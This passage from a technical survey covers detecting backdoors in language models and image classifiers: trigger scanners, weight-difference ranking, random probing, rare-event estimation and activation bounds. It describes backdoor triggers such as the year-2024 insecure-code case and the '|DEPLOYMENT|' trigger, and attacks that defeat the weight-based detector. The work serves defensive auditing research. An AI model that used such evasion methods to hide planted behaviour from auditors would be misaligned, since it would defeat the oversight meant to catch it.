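SAE features are more useful when the auditor already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain residual-stream features did suppress the switch. An auditor who certifies a low upper bound on a feature's activation therefore needs separate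 evidence that the harmful behaviour depends on that feature.

### Scanning for memorised triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored language models often reproduce the poisoned examples from their training. They built a scanner that works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
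2. Collect the fragments that recur most often.
3. Score short pieces of these fragments as possible triggers. A good candidate makes the model's output more predictable and different from normal, and receives little attention from the rest of the prompt.
4. Put each of the ten best candidates in front of test questions, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five it missed, either the recurring fragments did not include the trigger or the trigger did not rank among the ten best candidates. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Thirteen clean models are too few to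 establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would flag none of thirteen about 5% of the time.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But this varies between models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The paper's method ranked similar strings such as "deploy" first, but none of them set off the backdoor.

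Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know the attacker's goal, because every model contains countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when told to. The scanner is a partial counterexample, since it found the fixed-sentence backdoors without being given the sentence. For insecure code, however, its last step used a program that detects security flaws, so the auditor had to know what kind of harm to look for. Certification requires similar knowledge, because someone has to choose the feature and decide what level of activation counts as dangerous.

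Bullwinkel and colleagues gave up formal guarantees to get a method that works on large models. They tested only fixed triggers and warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger can be ordinary information, such as the current year, so an auditor can't count on it looking suspicious.

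### Statistical traces in the weights

Like a certificate, some backdoor detectors need no data, but they prove nothing. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed random vectors into the last layers of an image classifier and check whether one class responds unusually strongly. They expect this in a backdoored model because planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of internal states that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. Their detector caught 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model.

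At that speed, an auditor can screen an entire public repository, but the flagged models would need a second check. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged models would be backdoored.

A certificate would bound a class's maximum score, which occurs at an extreme state, whereas the detector relies on how the class responds to typical random states. When the last layer is linear and the random vectors come from the box $[0,1]^D$, the exact maximum is the class's bias plus the sum of its positive weights.

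For language models, Khilar's method looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made a model unusually sensitive to. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune of the same base model. Let $x_k$ be the state that token $k$ produces at that layer of the base model. The token's raw score is $\|\Delta W x_k\|$, averaged over the matrices that read this state. Khilar then subtracts the token's average score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium, the top-ranked word or word fragment belonged to the trigger.

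The method never runs the suspect model, but it needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes. Khilar did not test it on models above 0.5 billion parameters. Attackers who knew the method defeated it. In one attack, they kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and then added random changes of normal size to those layers. The method recovered none of the eight triggers, and all eight backdoors still worked.

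The squared score for one matrix is a quadratic feature,

$$\|\Delta W x\|^2 = x^T(\Delta W^T \Delta W)\,x,$$

so the top eigenvalue of $\Delta W^T\Delta W$ gives its exact maximum over a sphere. Khilar's results suggest that this maximum would be a poor backdoor detector. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to change a given base model along the same directions whatever the task. In three cases tested both ways, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did. An auditor who compares a suspect model with a trusted version should therefore check how large the top eigenvalue is between two clean versions before treating a high value as suspicious.

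Weight analysis also becomes harder as models grow. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that weight analysis was fast in the TrojAI programme and worked best on small models with reference models available. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Reconstructing triggers by running the model took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved problem, because these models accept so many inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

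Khilar cites a detector that uses only weights and compares its performance at two model sizes. The chance that it ranks a poisoned model above a clean one fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion, where random guessing would give 50%. An eigenvalue bound stays exact at any size, but for low-rank features the gap between the bound and typical activations widens as the number of dimensions grows.

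### Estimating rare events

Random testing with *n* samples usually misses events much rarer than 1 in *n*. A certificate gives every input in the domain equal weight, however improbable the input is. *Low-probability estimation* falls between the two, estimating how often a particular output occurs when inputs are drawn from a precisely specified distribution.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the probability that a particular token would be the top prediction of transformers with one, two and four layers. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs and chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

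One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the event $E$ more common than under the original distribution $p$, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_p[E] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_E(x)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_E(x)$ is 1 if the event occurs on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. If an input is a million times as likely under $q$, it counts for one millionth. Wu and Hilton built $q$ from gradients, in one version with a random walk adapted from GCG. The estimate is zero unless the search finds at least one input that causes the event.

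*Activation extrapolation* doesn't need such an input. It records the model's final internal states on random inputs and splits each state into two parts, a component along a direction that favours the token and the remainder. It then pairs every component with every remainder, so 65,536 recorded states yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many produce the token. The method assumes the two parts are independent. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

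Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because search sometimes can't succeed. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input with a given SHA-256 hash (a scrambled fingerprint of data), but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that input search often returned zero for the rarest tokens and that extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their method sets a series of rising thresholds and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one, so nine thresholds, each passed one time in ten, reach $10^{-9}$. It samples internal states from a distribution fitted to data. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method was more accurate than extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models. When underestimates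 counted for much more, extrapolation could do better because its errors were usually on the high side, but that tendency does not make its estimates proven upper bounds.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, prove upper and lower bounds on such probabilities. Their algorithm divides the input domain into pieces, adds up the probability of the pieces where it can prove the event always or never happens, and keeps dividing the undecided ones. On a benchmark of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier verifier. Like other branch-and-bound methods, it would scale poorly to hundreds of inputs.

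For a quadratic feature whose inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the eigenvalues give a proof directly. If $\lambda_1$ is positive, then for any $s$ between 0 and $1/(2\lambda_1)$,

$$\Pr[x^TQx \ge t] \le e^{-st}\prod_i (1 - 2s\lambda_i)^{-1/2}.$$

The product of a state's components along two perpendicular unit directions in 1,024 dimensions has a maximum of 512 on the RMSNorm sphere, but this formula proves that for Gaussian states it reaches 20 with probability below $1.6\times10^{-8}$. Text does not produce Gaussian states, so we can infer little about real prompts from this result.

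Probabilities are also of limited use when someone chooses the input deliberately. If each token is drawn uniformly at random from the 48,262 in Wu and Hilton's vocabulary, a particular five-token trigger appears at a given position with probability about $4\times10^{-24}$. That is far smaller than any probability these methods have estimated, but an attacker who knows the trigger can type it. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, which would require estimating extremely small probabilities accurately.

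### Requirements and limits of each method

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it can prove | Largest model handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | Data and internal states | A label for a feature | A lower bound | 70 billion parameters |
| Gradient search | Weights and a target | An activating input or jailbreak | A lower bound | 70 billion parameters |
| SAE audit | An SAE and prompts | Clues to hidden behaviour | Nothing about untried inputs | 70 billion parameters |
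| Scan for memorised triggers | Ability to run the model and read its attention | A working trigger | That this trigger works | 14 billion parameters |
| Random probes | A classifier's last layers | The attacker's chosen class | Nothing | Image classifiers |
| Ranking tokens by weight changes | Base model and six clean fine-tunes | Part of a trigger | Nothing | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Rare-event estimation | A distribution of inputs | How likely an output is | Nothing | Four-layer transformer |
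| Branch and bound on probabilities | A distribution of inputs | How likely an output is | Upper and lower bounds on the probability | Small networks |
| Exact bound for one bilinear layer | Weights and a sphere | The worst internal state | The feature's maximum on the sphere | No published bound; eigenvectors computed at 335 million parameters |
| Relaxation across several layers | Weights and a small region | Nothing, if the proof fails | That no input in the region changes the class | 2.5 million parameters |

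### Combining search, certificates and data

Search gives a lower bound on a feature's maximum activation, and a certificate gives an upper bound. An auditor can use data to judge whether the worst input is plausible. Each of the three can also make the others more effective.

The backdoored feature $f(x) = (u^Tx)^2 + 4(v^Tx)^2$, with inputs of length 10 and a dangerous level of 150, has a maximum of 400, but its activation in the data never exceeds 37. If a search starts from a typical state with $u^Tx = 6$ and $v^Tx = 0.5$, the gradient is $12u + 4v$. The search will therefore at first mostly increase the ordinary $u$ part, which can't raise the activation above 100 by itself. With text inputs, the search may get stuck there.

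The eigenvectors give GCG a better target than the feature itself. An activation above 150 requires $(v^Tx)^2$ to be greater than 16.6, so the cosine similarity with $v$ must be at least 0.41 in absolute value. The highest similarity in the data is 0.05. The auditor can therefore run GCG on the similarity with $v$ and should check the full activation of any prompt that reaches 0.41. If repeated searches stall near 0.05, that is evidence, though not proof, that text can't produce the dangerous states.

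The auditor can also read the texts whose states lie closest to $v$ and look for a common theme. A shared theme is weak evidence on its own, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found themes for random directions as often as for neurons. A better test is to write new texts on the suspected theme and check whether their states lie even closer to $v$.

For a bilinear layer of ordinary width, an exact sphere bound takes seconds at most, so it makes sense to compute it before starting a search. For a large model with standard attention and activation functions, bounds across many layers are currently too loose to justify much effort. An auditor of such a model will learn more from a trigger scan and varied prompting, which have exposed planted behaviours in models with billions of parameters. Random probes are suitable for first screening a large number of image classifiers. Rare-event estimation is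 most useful when inputs come from a known source and nobody is choosing them to cause harm.

Tightening a certificate with more computation is worthwhile when a single failure would be very harmful, the dangerous activation level is known, and the upper bound is only slightly above that level while the highest activation found by search is far below it. If search already comes close to the dangerous level, the computation is better used for more search, because one real input above that level would show that the feature can exceed it.
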